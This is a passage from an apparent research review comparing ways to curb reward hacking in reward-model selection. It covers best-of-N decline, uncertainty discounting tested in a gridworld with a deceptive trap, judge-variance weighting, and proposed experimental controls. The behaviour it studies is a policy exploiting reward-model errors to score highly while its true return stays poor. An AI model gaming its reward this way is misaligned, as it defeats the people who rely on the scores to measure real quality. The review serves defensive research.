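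On GSM8K, with several language models and the reward model that Yu and colleagues mainly used, accuracy under best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while accuracy under the new method leveled off. Yu and colleagues, whose team includes one of the same researchers, report that the method prevents the fall but often fails to beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N. They think it falls short because it treats all unusual responses alike, including good ones that the reward model scores correctly.

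Limiting drift can still be worth more than estimating label uncertainty, as it was in Liu, Lu and Sun's PRISM experiment.

### Combining annotator and ensemble disagreement

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* tests annotator and ensemble disagreement separately and together. A program learns to move through a grid of 36 squares, where the goal pays 10 and a trap pays 4. The trap's reward is deceptive, because entering it counts against the program's true objective. Five estimators predict the long-run value of each move, and three simulated annotators give marks for it. The program chooses the move with the highest value of

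average estimate / (1 + λ(0.5*s*ₑ + 0.5*s*ₐ)),

where *s*ₑ is the standard deviation among the estimators and *s*ₐ the standard deviation among the annotators.

| Discount for | Average trap visits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.2 |
| Annotator disagreement | 9 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 4 |
| Both | 0 |

Ensemble disagreement helped more than annotator disagreement, and the two together worked best. But the experiment's design guarantees that annotator disagreement is informative, because one simulated annotator rates the trap erratically, so the annotators disagree most where the reward is deceptive. If all three had consistently rated the trap highly, their disagreement would have been zero. The results therefore don't show how often human disagreement would indicate a reward model's errors.

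The reported benefit is also partly inconsistent. With both discounts, the program's average observed return was 9.1 and its true return was −4.0, a gap of 13.1, but the paper gives the gap as 3.2. The program avoided the trap, but its true return was still negative.

The formula would need changing for most reward models because shifting every score by the same amount can change which response it selects. Suppose response A scores 4 and its uncertainty makes the divisor 2, while B scores 3 with a divisor of 1.2. The discounted scores are 2.0 and 2.5, so B is selected. Subtracting 5 from both original scores changes no Bradley–Terry prediction, but the discounted scores become −0.5 and −1.7, so A is selected. Subtracting an uncertainty penalty from each score instead of dividing avoids this problem.

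Other combinations use only machine scores. *Judging the Judges* (2026) proposes a training reward from several language-model judges. It calculates an expected mark and a variance from the probabilities each judge assigns to the possible marks, then gives more weight to judges with lower variance. If one judge's expected mark is 4 with a variance of 0.25 and another's is 2 with a variance of 1, the weighted average is 3.6 instead of 3.0. The method can also drop cases on which the judges disagree. However, a judge with low variance can still be wrong, and its mark would then get the most weight.

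Zou and colleagues also ran DARC with three reward models. They calculated an entropic value from each model's scores for the reworded responses, then combined the three values with a rule that gives extra weight to the lowest. The selected answers scored higher on average than those chosen by best-of-N, but the test scores came from the same three reward models, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer those answers.

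### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare a penalty based on human raters with one based on a reward-model ensemble, using the same candidates and budget. Even tests of a single penalty often change several things at once. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which ranks lists of recommended items, subtracts a multiple of ensemble disagreement from the average score. It compares one reward model with the whole ensemble method, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, a limitation noted in the paper.

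A fair comparison would have to give each method the same number of ratings. With 40,000 ratings, a developer could have four people rate each of 10,000 responses, or one person rate each of 40,000. Only the first option lets the developer directly estimate how much raters disagree about a response, but the second gives the reward models more varied training data, which an ensemble can use.

The experiment would also need a control for selecting less aggressively. Afrin and Shihab plan similar controls to test whether training on prompts that divide judges works better than ordinary training. They would match the amount of training and the initial scores, and they warn that divisive prompts may also produce longer responses. A simple control for selection is to shuffle the penalties among the candidates for each prompt. If shuffled penalties worked as well as the real ones, the benefit would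 not come from identifying uncertain responses. Best-of-Poisson's good result makes this a real possibility.

Jiang and colleagues' dataset could support a small pilot. Researchers could use 12 of each response's 25 raters to estimate the spread of its ratings and the other 13 to judge the selected responses. An ensemble of reward models would score the same candidates. Researchers would also need a second test with checkable answers, because the 13 judges could share a mistaken preference with the 12 raters.
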